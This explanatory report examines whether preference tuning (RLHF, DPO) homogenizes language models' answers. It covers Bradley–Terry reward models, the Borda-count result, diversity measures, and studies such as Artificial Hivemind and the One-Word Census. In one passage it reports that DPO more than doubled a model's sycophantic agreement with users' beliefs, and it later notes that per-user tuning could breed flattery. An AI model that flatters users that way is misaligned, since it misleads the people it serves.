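# Does Training AI Models on Average Human Approval Make Their Answers and Views More Alike?

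## How models are trained on human approval

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, in two phases. They first train a network to predict text, mostly from the web, and then adjust it to answer questions in a way people like. Much of the second phase has relied on people reading two answers to the same question and picking the better one. Developers combine many people's choices into a single score and train the model to produce answers that score well. The best-known version of this method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

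People disagree about what makes an answer good, and pooling their choices settles the disagreement by some rule, even if nobody chose that rule. The worry is that the rule favours whatever most people find acceptable, so that models give everyone much the same answers, express a narrower range of views, and gradually draw users toward those views. Researchers call this loss of variety homogenization. It can occur within one model, between models, or among the people who use them. Without knowing how the training works, it is hard to judge whether averaged approval causes homogenization.

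### From a base model to an assistant

Given a prompt, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until it draws an end marker. The probability of a whole answer y to prompt x, written π(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model therefore defines a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. If asked a hundred times to recommend a novel, it might name one book sixty times and forty others once each. Later training moves probability from some answers to others.

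The first phase produces a base model, which has learned only to continue text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an act on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model that the Allen Institute for AI trained further, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

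That further training is meant to remove some variety. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a model should contain information about a misconception held by half the population, but that half of its answers on the subject should not present the misconception as fact.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. The developer continues the same next-token training, now on example answers, and the model learns to imitate them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this step for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose method other developers followed. Its SFT data consisted of about 13,000 prompts with answers by hired contractors. Developers now rely mostly on answers from other models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the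 Allen Institute fine-tuned its reasoning model Olmo 3 Think on about 2.3 million examples whose reasoning came from just two other models. No one compares answers at this stage, but imitating a narrow set of examples could by itself make a model's answers more alike.

### Turning choices into a score

For the comparisons, Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors rank between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. (A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.) They then trained a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, r. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the gap between two scores into the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

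P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, because only the gaps matter. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible, in practice by minimizing the average of −log P over those choices.

Developers normally give the reward model the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one, but not who chose between them. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term hidden context for information that affects the choice but isn't given to the reward model. In their example, an AI assistant helps high-school students with college admissions and learns from its customers' feedback. High-income customers make up 80% of the total and would rather read about topics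 other than the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students, while the other 20% need to hear about it.

Such data reveal the population preference probability, which is the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers one given answer, A, to another, B. Each person who prefers A counts as 1, each who prefers B as 0 and each who is indifferent as ½, and the probability is the average of these values over the population. In this example it is 0.8 in favour of the other content, and the best-fitting Bradley–Terry gap is the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2, about 1.39. A population of identical customers who each waver and pick the other content eight times in ten would produce the same two numbers. The score therefore does not show whether customers disagree with one another or are each unsure, and it does not measure how much the grant matters to the students who need it. *AI Alignment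 From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying assumption that annotators are interchangeable and that their conflicts are noise around a common truth.

Training can average people's preferences even when only one person judges each pair of answers. To save money, OpenAI had a single contractor judge most of the InstructGPT comparisons, so the data seldom show whether two people would have disagreed about the same pair. The averaging happens when one network is fitted to thousands of choices by different people. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, the resulting scores rank answers by their Borda score, the average probability that a person prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative.

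### Optimizing the score

With a reward model in hand, the developer has the language model answer a batch of prompts, scores each answer, and adjusts the model to make the high-scoring answers more probable. Too much of this and the model drifts toward text that scores well only because the reward model is wrong about it. Developers therefore charge a cost for departing from the reference model, which is the model as it stood before preference tuning (usually the SFT model). The objective is to find the π that maximizes

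average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over training prompts x and the answers y that the model gives to them. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over the same answers. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the tuned model favours answers that the reference model would rarely have given. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those of the reference model, and the penalty preserves diversity, where unchecked optimization could collapse onto single high-reward answers. Loss of variety was a known hazard of the method from early on.

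The weight β determines how strongly training penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. A smaller β lets the model change more to increase its reward, so in the rest of this report, a smaller β means stronger optimization. This notation varies between papers. Halpern and colleagues, for example, write the weight on the KL term as β⁻¹, so in their formulas a larger β means stronger optimization. Readers can easily interpret a result backwards when comparing papers.

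Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. They showed that β · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] can stand in for the reward, up to a term that cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss for each pair, with A the preferred answer and B the rejected one:

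loss = −log σ(β log [π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)] − β log [π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)])

Here σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), the same curve as before. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and a pair gets more weight when the model still ranks the rejected answer higher. RLHF and DPO together make up preference tuning. Both average preferences in much the same way, because they use the same anonymous choices and the same formula.

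### Training without human approval

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a newer training stage, has grown quickly since 2024. A program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests, and the result is the reward, with no human approval involved. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models drop the KL penalty at this stage, partly because these rewards are less prone to over-optimization than a reward model. A model trained this way can move far from its starting point, and perhaps lose variety, for reasons unrelated to human taste.

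Some preference tuning is also now done without human raters. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, built 200,000 preference pairs for their reasoning model by taking the "preferred" answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the "rejected" one from a far weaker model in the same family, Qwen3 0.6B. For the chat version, they added pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7B model's rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with what the user already believes) more than doubled after DPO. Evidently, pairs that no human judged can produce a habit that looks like the result of human approval. It is harder to say how far the largest companies have moved away from human raters. Lambert writes that they still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

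The order of the stages varies too. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning for OLMo 2 7B, but SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage for another open model, Apertus 1.5 8B. Some recent recipes, including those of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, train about ten specialist models and then have a single model learn from all of them. Comparing a base model with the finished product therefore lumps several possible causes together. The Olmo 3 release is useful here because it includes a checkpoint after every stage. It also includes "RL-Zero" models, for which the team applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The mathematics and code versions never went through SFT or preference tuning, so they can serve as a control. (The ordinary Olmo 3 reasoning model is a less clean case, since its reinforcement learning mixes checkable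 answers with chat prompts that another model grades.)

### Whose approval

"Approval" can mean three things that are easy to confuse. Population approval is the average approval of everyone who might use a model. User approval is the satisfaction of the person who asked. Rater approval is the judgement of the people a company hires to compare answers.

The mathematical results concern population approval, with raters drawn at random, but companies mostly collect rater approval. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, most of them English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a survey, three quarters were under 35. OpenAI also selected candidates whose rankings of sample answers matched the researchers' own, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. The researchers then wrote the labelling instructions and settled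 doubtful cases in a shared chat room. Even so, two contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the results carried over to other people by hiring a second group of contractors without the screening. This group preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor, GPT-3, about as often as the original group did. Both groups came from the same two vendors, though, so the test provides little evidence about the wider public. The researchers claimed only to have aligned the model with a specific group, and they doubted that the average rater's preference is the right target where people disagree. They suggested giving raters from a minority group more weight when the text mainly affects that group.

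Training a model on each user's own approval might well make its answers more varied. A model that pleased each person separately would tell a socialist and a libertarian different things about taxation, though much of it might be flattery. The InstructGPT raters could not provide this individual feedback, since they had to guess the intentions of users they never met. Hiring more representative raters would not provide it either. In the Pell Grant example, the raters are the customers themselves, and the low-income students still lose out because everyone's ratings are pooled.

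### The argument in five premises

The argument that averaged approval makes answers and opinions more alike starts with minority-preferred answers, which a smaller group ranks first but most people do not.

1. The pooled score ranks answers by average approval.
2. Optimization concentrates output on the top-ranked answer.
3. Minority-preferred answers therefore disappear.
4. Models then express fewer views.
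5. Users' views follow.

Each premise can fail separately, so each needs its own evidence. Premise 1 fails if the raters differ from the population, or if the reward model generalizes badly from its training pairs to new kinds of answers. Premise 2 depends on β and on how long training runs, since a large enough KL penalty largely preserves the reference model's spread of answers.

Premise 3 can fail even when premise 2 holds, because a prompt may supply the missing information. If an applicant writes that her family cannot afford college, her income is no longer part of the hidden context, and a well-fitted reward model can then give a high score to an answer about the Pell Grant. An applicant who does not mention money, perhaps because she has never heard of the grant, still gets the answer the majority prefers.

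Premise 4 depends on the doubtful assumption that fewer answers means fewer views. A model can give everyone the same balanced summary of a dispute, which contains several views, or it can phrase one opinion in many different ways. Most of the narrowing could also come from imitation during SFT or training on checkable answers, rather than from training on approval. Premise 5 is about people, who may disbelieve a chatbot, argue with it, or use it only for uncontroversial tasks such as fixing spreadsheets.

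## What homogenization means and how it is measured

If training on average human approval homogenizes models, their answers should become less varied. Testing this requires a measure of variety and a baseline, such as the same model before a stage of training, other models, or people answering the same question. Many studies report only how similar a set of answers is. Similarity can be high because models have lost variety or because the question allows few answers, and much of the recent dispute is about how to distinguish these two causes.

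### Whose variety, and variety of what

Suppose ten models each recommend a novel ten times. If each model has a different favourite and names it every time, the pooled recommendations contain ten novels with ten mentions each. The pool is the same if every model names the same ten novels once each. Pooled recommendations therefore can't show whether each model repeats itself but differs from the others, or varies its answers but gives the same ones as the others. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, make the same point with two forests of fifty species, one with every species in every plot and the other with a single species in each plot.

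Many people who ask one assistant get the same answer when there is repetition within a model, and they gain little by asking a second assistant if there is also similarity between models.

Neither shows that models are narrower than people, who might also recommend the same few novels. Showing that requires a comparison with human answers, which Wenger and Kenett made using standard creativity tests. According to the summary in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did, even after adjustment for differences in structure.

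Answers can differ in wording, ideas or stance. "Ban cars from the city centre, because the fumes make people ill" and "Exhaust is reason enough to keep cars out of town" differ only in wording. "Ban them, so that children can play in the street" adds an idea but takes the same stance. "A ban would ruin the shops" changes the stance. A model could produce a thousand different arguments for the ban and none against it. The fear that models express fewer views is about stance, but the studies below mostly measure ideas, or a mixture of ideas and wording.

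### Four measures

**Cosine similarity.** An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get lists pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two lists is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths as vectors. It is 1 when the lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, the two-number lists (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1, so their cosine similarity is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8.

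Researchers usually average the cosine over all pairs of answers, but different patterns of similarity can produce the same average. Ten answers make 45 pairs. If nine answers are identical and the tenth is unrelated to them, 36 pairs have a cosine of 1 and nine have a cosine of 0, so the average is 0.8. Ten mild rephrasings of one sentence also average 0.8 if every pair has a cosine of 0.8.

**The Vendi score.** Friedman and Dieng adapted a measure from ecology in *The Vendi Score* (2022). One puts the similarities of n answers into an n-by-n table, divides every entry by n, and computes the table's eigenvalues λ. These are n non-negative numbers that add up to 1 and describe how the answers spread over independent directions. The score is

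exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

The Vendi score runs from 1, when all the answers are identical, to n, when all are completely dissimilar. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), a benchmark of such measures, therefore describes it as an effective number of different answers. For the nine identical answers and one unrelated answer, the eigenvalues are 0.9, 0.1 and eight zeros, and the score is 1.38. For the ten rephrasings, they are 0.82 and nine values of 0.02, and the score is 2.38. The score distinguishes the two sets, but it is higher for the rephrasings than for the set that contains an unrelated answer. It depends entirely on the similarities used to calculate it.

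**Contradiction.** *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (2022) uses a model that labels whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If three replies to someone with a job offer are "Accept it", "You should take the job" and "Turn it down", the first two agree and both contradict the third. In the paper's tests, people judged sets of replies more varied when they contained more contradictions and less varied when more replies followed from one another. Of the four measures, this one comes closest to measuring stance, but it can miss differences between compatible ideas, such as describing time as a river and describing it as a thief.

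**Exact matching.** If every answer is one word, a researcher can count identical answers. If eight of ten answers to "Name a fruit" are "apple" and two are "mango", the top share is 80%. The effective number is 1.65, using the same formula as before with the shares 0.8 and 0.2 in place of the eigenvalues. This method doesn't need an embedding model, but it works only for very short answers.

### The Artificial Hivemind study

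Much of the debate concerns one large study, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). It filtered real conversations with GPT-4 to collect about 26,000 English requests with no single right answer, such as requests for jokes, slogans and short stories. More than 70 models answered 100 of these requests 50 times each, and the paper describes 25 of the models in detail. Some rare answers were lost because, as the models generated each token, the software excluded the least likely options, which together make up about a tenth of the probability.

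Answers from the same model to the same request were much alike. Jiang and colleagues averaged the cosine over all pairs of the 50 answers each model gave to a request, and the average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. Two Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page, but this is weaker evidence because one company makes both.

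The researchers also took the 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers to each request and counted how many of the 25 models had produced them. The average was about eight. If each model gave its own distinct kind of answer, all 50 would come from one model. The study's best-known example is a plot of metaphors about time, which appear to form two groups, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers.

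Jiang and colleagues also tested whether automated scoring reflects what people like. They had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and 25 people judge each of 500 pairs, for a total of 31,250 judgements, whereas most of the InstructGPT comparisons had a single judge. People split almost evenly on many of the pairs. Jiang and colleagues then compared the average ratings with scores from six reward models and four automated judges, which are language models asked to grade answers.

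Over all 750 answers, the correlation between scores and people's average rating was 0.33 for the reward models, ranging from 0.08 to 0.46 across individual models, and 0.31 for the judges. On the 90 answers where people's ratings differed most, the correlation fell to 0.23 for the reward models and 0.25 for the judges, and on the 30 most disputed, to −0.07 and 0.07. The correlations also fell among answers with similar average ratings. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models give different scores to answers that people like about equally, and that training will then favour one of these answers for no good reason.

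The evidence for this is mixed. When the researchers instead defined disagreement as the share of raters outside the majority, the reward models' correlation did not fall (0.38 on both the top 90 and the top 30). A correlation over 30 answers also has a standard error of nearly 0.2. Any imperfect scorer's correlation should fall somewhat among answers of similar quality, because selecting them removes the differences that a correlation measures. The size of the fall depended heavily on how the answers were selected. The reward models' correlation dropped to between 0.10 and 0.16 when the researchers picked the most similar 40% from all requests together, but stayed between 0.28 and 0.33 when they picked them separately within each request.

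The test is also limited to showing how well reward models track average approval, because it compares the scores with average ratings. A reward model that tracked average approval perfectly would still fail the low-income students in the Pell Grant example.

### What the similarity figures show

In September 2026 Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined the study, partly using the original answers, which Jiang and colleagues had shared. They also had 15 mostly newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each write 50 metaphors about time. They then used Claude Fable 5 to record what each of the 750 metaphors compared time to.

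A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. (The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors.) In 2,150 of the original answers, from 43 models, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. One metaphor therefore dominates, with a long tail of others. The two groups in the original plot were misleading, since a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings preserves only 18–19% of the variance between answers in the original data.

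The models still do not look varied after this correction. Most of the tail in the newer data comes from five models that often answered with a list of metaphors. Of the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river. But time is an unusually narrow topic. Schaeffer and colleagues tried twelve topics, and the most common idea accounted for 68% of the metaphors about time but only 23% of those about nature. The count also depends on how one defines an idea. The river metaphors in the newer data made 49 distinguishable points about time, such as that no moment can be kept.

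Their more serious objection is to the 0.8 threshold. Jiang and colleagues gave one figure for comparison, a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 between randomly paired answers from the whole collection, and offered it only as a reference for the scale. Most of these pairs answer different requests, so they share neither topic nor format. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be more similar than that.

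Schaeffer and colleagues looked instead at pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. To find such pairs, they had Claude Fable 5 label the ideas in answers to 15 requests, and separately clustered the embeddings of answers to 50 requests. The pairs found with labels had a median cosine similarity of 0.70, and 20% exceeded 0.8. The pairs found by clustering had a median of 0.72, and 32% exceeded 0.8. A high cosine similarity is thus weak evidence of a shared idea. A pair that shares an idea has a higher similarity than a pair that doesn't about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

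Part of the effect remains, because many answers probably do repeat one another's ideas. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs of answers to the same request had a similarity above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is 1.9 to 3.1 times the rate among pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues accept the measurement but dispute its interpretation. On their own data, they found an average similarity within models of 0.805, which agrees with the original figure.

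The count of eight models is similarly hard to interpret, because nobody knows what the count would be for 25 independent human writers. The expected count is one if the models never overlap, and about 22 of the 25 if 50 answers are drawn at random from the 1,250.

Neither study has a human baseline, which is the largest gap in both. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a group of human writers might do so nearly as often as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses in a small pilot on three requests, but discarded the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

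### The One-Word Census

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) uses a simpler design that avoids embeddings and includes a human comparison. Between July and early October 2026, Parikh asked 105 models to name a member of each of 95 categories, with prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Parikh also asked them to pick any word, which made 96 prompts in total. The models answered each prompt up to eight times, giving 78,348 valid answers.

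In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of all answers from all models. The Sahara made up 99% of answers for deserts, oak 95% for trees, hammer 95% for tools and rose 92% for flowers. In the median category, the top answer made up 58%. The most varied category was virtues, where the top answer, honesty, made up 23%. Asked for any word at all, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. When models didn't give the top answer, they still tended to agree on another. For example, when they named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% of the answers were mustard.

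The one-word limit does not explain this, because oak still came first in 95% of replies when the limit was removed. Names are an exception. When asked for a painter in one word, the models most often gave Picasso, but without the limit they named Vincent van Gogh first.

#### How the score works

Parikh scores each model by surprisal, which measures how improbable its answers are given the answers of all the other models. For an answer *a*,

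surprisal(a) = −log₂ [(count of a + 1) / (N + V)]

where the count and the total N cover the other models' answers only, and V is the number of distinct answers in the category. Adding 1 to the count prevents an answer that nobody else gave from having an infinite score. The unit is the bit, and each extra bit means that an answer is half as likely.

The results for "Pick a word" can serve as an example. There were 816 valid answers with 122 distinct words, including "serendipity" 372 times and "lantern" 24 times. Suppose one of the models said "serendipity" six times, "lantern" once, and once a word that no other model used. Removing its eight answers leaves 808, with 366 of "serendipity" and 23 of "lantern". The denominator is 808 + 122 = 930, and the scores are

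- serendipity: −log₂(367/930) = 1.34 bits
- lantern: −log₂(24/930) = 5.28 bits
- the unique word: −log₂(1/930) = 9.86 bits

The average over the eight answers is (6 × 1.34 + 5.28 + 9.86)/8, or about 2.9 bits. A model's overall score is the average over all its answers in all categories.

A model's score depends on which other models are in the sample, including others from its own family. To check whether the choice of models determined the result, Parikh compared each model only with models from other families. The ranking was almost unchanged (a rank correlation of 0.993).

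#### Comparison with people

Parikh could compare the models with people in 20 categories, using published norms from 2004. Psychologists had asked American undergraduates to list members of each category, and Parikh used the first item on each student's list. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories.

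| Answer | Share of models' answers | Share of students' first answers |
|---|---|---|
| Oak (tree) | 95% | 31% |
| Doctor (occupation) | 32% | 33% |
| Orange (fruit) | 0.4% | 14% |
| Tomato (vegetable) | 0.2% | 11% |
| United States (country) | 0.2% | 66% |

The country category is one of the two exceptions, because most of the students named their own country. Oranges better illustrate what the models leave out. They were a common first choice among the students but appear in only three of 828 model answers.

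Because each model answered eight times, the results mix repetition within models with similarity between them. Parikh therefore also gave each model one vote, for its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with complete human data. The top answer then received 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the students'. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for students.

The comparison is not a matched experiment, because the students listed as many items as they could and the models gave only one. Small changes in wording can also matter. Models answered "diamond" 30% of the time when asked to "Name a gemstone" and 88% of the time when asked for "a precious stone", the wording in the norms. For the six categories where the wording differed, Parikh used the norms' wording with a smaller set of 44 models. The students were also a narrow group, and a wider population would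 probably have given more varied answers, which would increase the gap.

#### The test against word frequency

Parikh used a database of word frequencies to test whether the models simply repeat the most common words in their training text. The models' top answer was the most common of the words they gave in only 14 of 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but "carrot" made up 92% of the vegetable answers and "potato" appeared four times in 828. On average, the top answer made up 63% of answers, compared with the 12% expected if the models had picked among the same words in proportion to their frequency.

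Word frequency does have some influence, since more common words tended to appear more often within a category (an average rank correlation of 0.30). The test also counts words in isolation, so it cannot rule out that oak appears unusually often in the training text as an example of a tree.

#### Differences between models and releases

The scores ranged from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5, the most conventional model, to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4, with the second-highest at 3.68. Models from the large American labs averaged 1.54 and those from Chinese labs 1.59, while small open models averaged 2.33 and models that hobbyists or small companies had tuned for personality averaged 2.50. The 87 models from major labs and enterprise vendors were slightly more concentrated than the full set, so the overall agreement does not come from the small models.

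Newer models are not always more conventional. Scores fell across releases of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen. For example, GPT-3.5 scored 2.06 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.24. Claude's scores fell until Opus 4.5 and later rose for some models, to 1.76 for Fable 5 and 1.98 for Sonnet 5.5, though Opus 5.5 scored 1.35. Across the six largest providers, the correlation between release order and score was −0.27. When Parikh compared only models of the same size class, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which could easily be due to chance.

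The census gives firm evidence that current models agree on default examples far more than a group of students did, but little evidence about longer answers. It does not measure stance, and a model that always names oak when asked for a tree might still argue both sides of a political question.

### Why similarity does not identify its cause

Training on averaged approval could produce these results. If companies hire raters with similar tastes, or if most raters dislike unfamiliar answers, their models will learn similar habits. But the companies also train on much of the same web text and fine-tune models on answers from other models. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and contamination with synthetic text as possible explanations, but do not identify the cause.

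Some of the agreement depends on how a company runs a finished model. Twenty-five models in the census let users turn off the reasoning that precedes an answer. They averaged 1.54 bits with their default settings and 2.10 with reasoning off, so the defaults made them more conventional without any further training. Sampling settings also matter. WizardLM-2 scored 3.04 in the main test but only 0.94 when Parikh asked for its most probable answer every time, because its first choices were ordinary and its unusual answers came from wide sampling.

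Later training can also increase variety. DeepSeek's v3-0324 and v3.2 share a base model, but v3-0324 scored 1.61 and v3.2 scored 3.23. Parikh also tested open models that have a checkpoint for each stage of training. In these models, the largest shift toward the common answers came with supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences.

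## Average approval as a voting rule

If preference tuning makes answers more alike than imitation already has, part of the reason must be which answers the pooled score ranks highest. Fitting one score to many people's choices is a way of counting votes, and different ways of counting produce different winners. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes training losses in general as implicit rules for combining preferences. The rule behind a Bradley–Terry reward model is the Borda count, a voting method from the eighteenth century.

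### The Borda theorem

In the theorem's setup, people compare random pairs of answers to one prompt, drawn from a fixed pool. P(y over z) is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to z, and the Borda score of y is the average of this probability over randomly drawn alternatives z. According to the theorem, if each answer can have its own reward and the rewards fit people's choices as well as possible, y has a higher reward than z exactly when y has a higher Borda score.

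The proof takes a few lines. Write d for the gap r(y) − r(z) and P for the share of people who prefer y. The loss for this pair is

−P · log σ(d) − (1 − P) · log(1 − σ(d))

and its slope in d is σ(d) − P, the predicted share minus the actual share. Raising r(y) raises d in every pair that contains y, so at the best fit these slopes must cancel out across the pairs. For every answer y, therefore,

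average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y over z)

The right-hand side is the Borda score of y. The left-hand side increases with r(y), and it is the same function for every answer if we count an answer's comparison with itself as a tie. So one answer has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

The theorem depends on several idealizations:

- Comparisons are unlimited, so they reveal the exact share for every pair.
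- The people who compare answers are a random sample of the population.
- The two answers in a pair come independently from the same pool.
- The reward of one answer places no constraint on the reward of another.
- Training reaches the best fit, and the best fit is finite. (If everyone prefers one answer to all the others, the best gap is infinite. A small penalty on large rewards solves this without changing the ranking.)

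The theorem does not require people to agree or any individual to follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in the proof to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Anderson and colleagues stated the theorem in nearly its present form in 2009. Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it for RLHF in 2023. In their Pell Grant example, the Borda scores are the two vote shares, 0.8 and 0.2. The Borda count always agrees with a majority vote when there are only two answers, but it may not when there are three.

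### When the majority's favourite loses

Suppose that 55% of people rank A over B over C, and 45% rank B over C over A. If every pair is equally common, the Borda scores are

- A: (0.55 + 0.55)/2 = 0.55
- B: (0.45 + 1)/2 = 0.725
- C: (0.45 + 0)/2 = 0.225

A majority prefers A to each rival, which makes A the Condorcet winner, yet B has the highest score. With A's reward set to 0, the best-fitting rewards are about 0 for A, 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C. They reproduce the actual shares poorly:

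| Comparison | Share who prefer the first answer | Share the rewards predict |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 37% |
| A against C | 55% | 73% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The predictions for A are wrong in both comparisons but average 55%, as the proof requires. One number per answer cannot match all three shares. Fitting B's unanimous win over C requires a large gap between their numbers, and the best fit creates that gap at the expense of predicting the wrong winner between A and B.

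Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example in which five people choose between red, blue and green. Three rank blue first and red second, while two rank red first and blue last. Red wins seven of the individual comparisons, blue six and green two, so RLHF would favour red even though most of the people prefer blue.

Average approval counts the size of each head-to-head win, whereas majority rule counts only which answer wins. A large win over a weak alternative can therefore outweigh a narrow loss to a strong one. This favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that divide them. Among ten answers, one that 70% of people rank first and 30% rank last scores 0.70, while one that everyone ranks third scores 0.78 because it beats seven of the other nine.

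The rule does not always work against minorities. Only 45% of people rank B first, but it wins because the other 55% find it tolerable. Answers lose when many people rank them near the bottom, as happens to A despite its majority support. A minority's favourite risks losing when the majority actively dislikes it or when, as with the Pell Grant, most people would rather read almost anything else.

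Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda's rule also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 55% pretended to rank C above B, B's score would fall to 0.45 and A would win with 0.55. Hired raters who follow instructions have little reason to do this, but an organized group of users sending feedback might.

### Near-duplicates and the pool of alternatives

If developers remove C from the pool, A wins with a score of 0.55 to B's 0.45 and a reward gap of 0.20, even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed.

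It also matters how often C appears. Let a, b and c be the shares of the pool that consist of A, B and C. A's lead over B in Borda score is then

0.05 · (a + b) − 0.45 · c

so B wins only if C makes up more than a tenth of the pool. Now suppose the pool contains reworded copies of the same answer, which people like equally well. With one B and one C, nine copies of A are enough for A to win. Nine copies of B, alongside one A and one C, also make A win, because B now spends most of its comparisons tying with its own copies instead of beating C. Extra copies of C help B. A developer cannot predict the effect of duplicates just by asking which answer has the most copies.

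In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that standard reward fitting has this weakness even when the copies are only approximate. They also demonstrate it on a single prompt, "Describe Paris", using GPT-4o mini to write the answers and simulate three types of rater, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original answers gave the highest average reward to descriptions about romance. After the researchers added near-duplicates, descriptions about art received the highest average reward.

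Their remedy weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closest to it, so near-duplicates split one weight between them. With these weights, adding the duplicates barely changed the rewards for the three topics. But the remedy depends on a measure of distance between texts, and embedding distances track differences in ideas only loosely, as the previous section showed. Procaccia and colleagues designed the test to show the problem and make no claim about how common it is.

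Near-duplicates should be common in practice, because the answers that raters compare usually come from language models. Rivers appeared in about 90% of the original hivemind answers about time. In a pool like that, about nine in ten comparisons for a weaving metaphor would be with a river, so its score would depend almost entirely on whether people prefer it to a river. The Borda count then comes close to a majority vote between each alternative and the river. An alternative that only a minority prefers to the river would rank below it, however well it did against everything else. A model that starts with little variety can therefore bias the scores toward the answers it already produces.

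### Majority-voted labels

Some papers describe RLHF as a different voting rule. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) likens reward-based training to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. The difference comes from how developers prepare the data. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects keep only the majority's choice for each pair of answers and fit the reward model to those choices. This produces the Copeland rule. In the example, A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A comes first.

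Majority labels discard the size of each win. A 55% preference and a unanimous one look the same, and the 45% who dislike A no longer affect the result. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) note in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that without majority labels, the Condorcet winner can lose even if every pair is compared equally often. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, cite a theorem that RLHF chooses the Condorcet winner when each comparison has a single labeller. The theorem cannot hold if many people each judge one pair from the same small pool, because the combined shares in the example would still be 55%, 55% and 100%, and B would still win.

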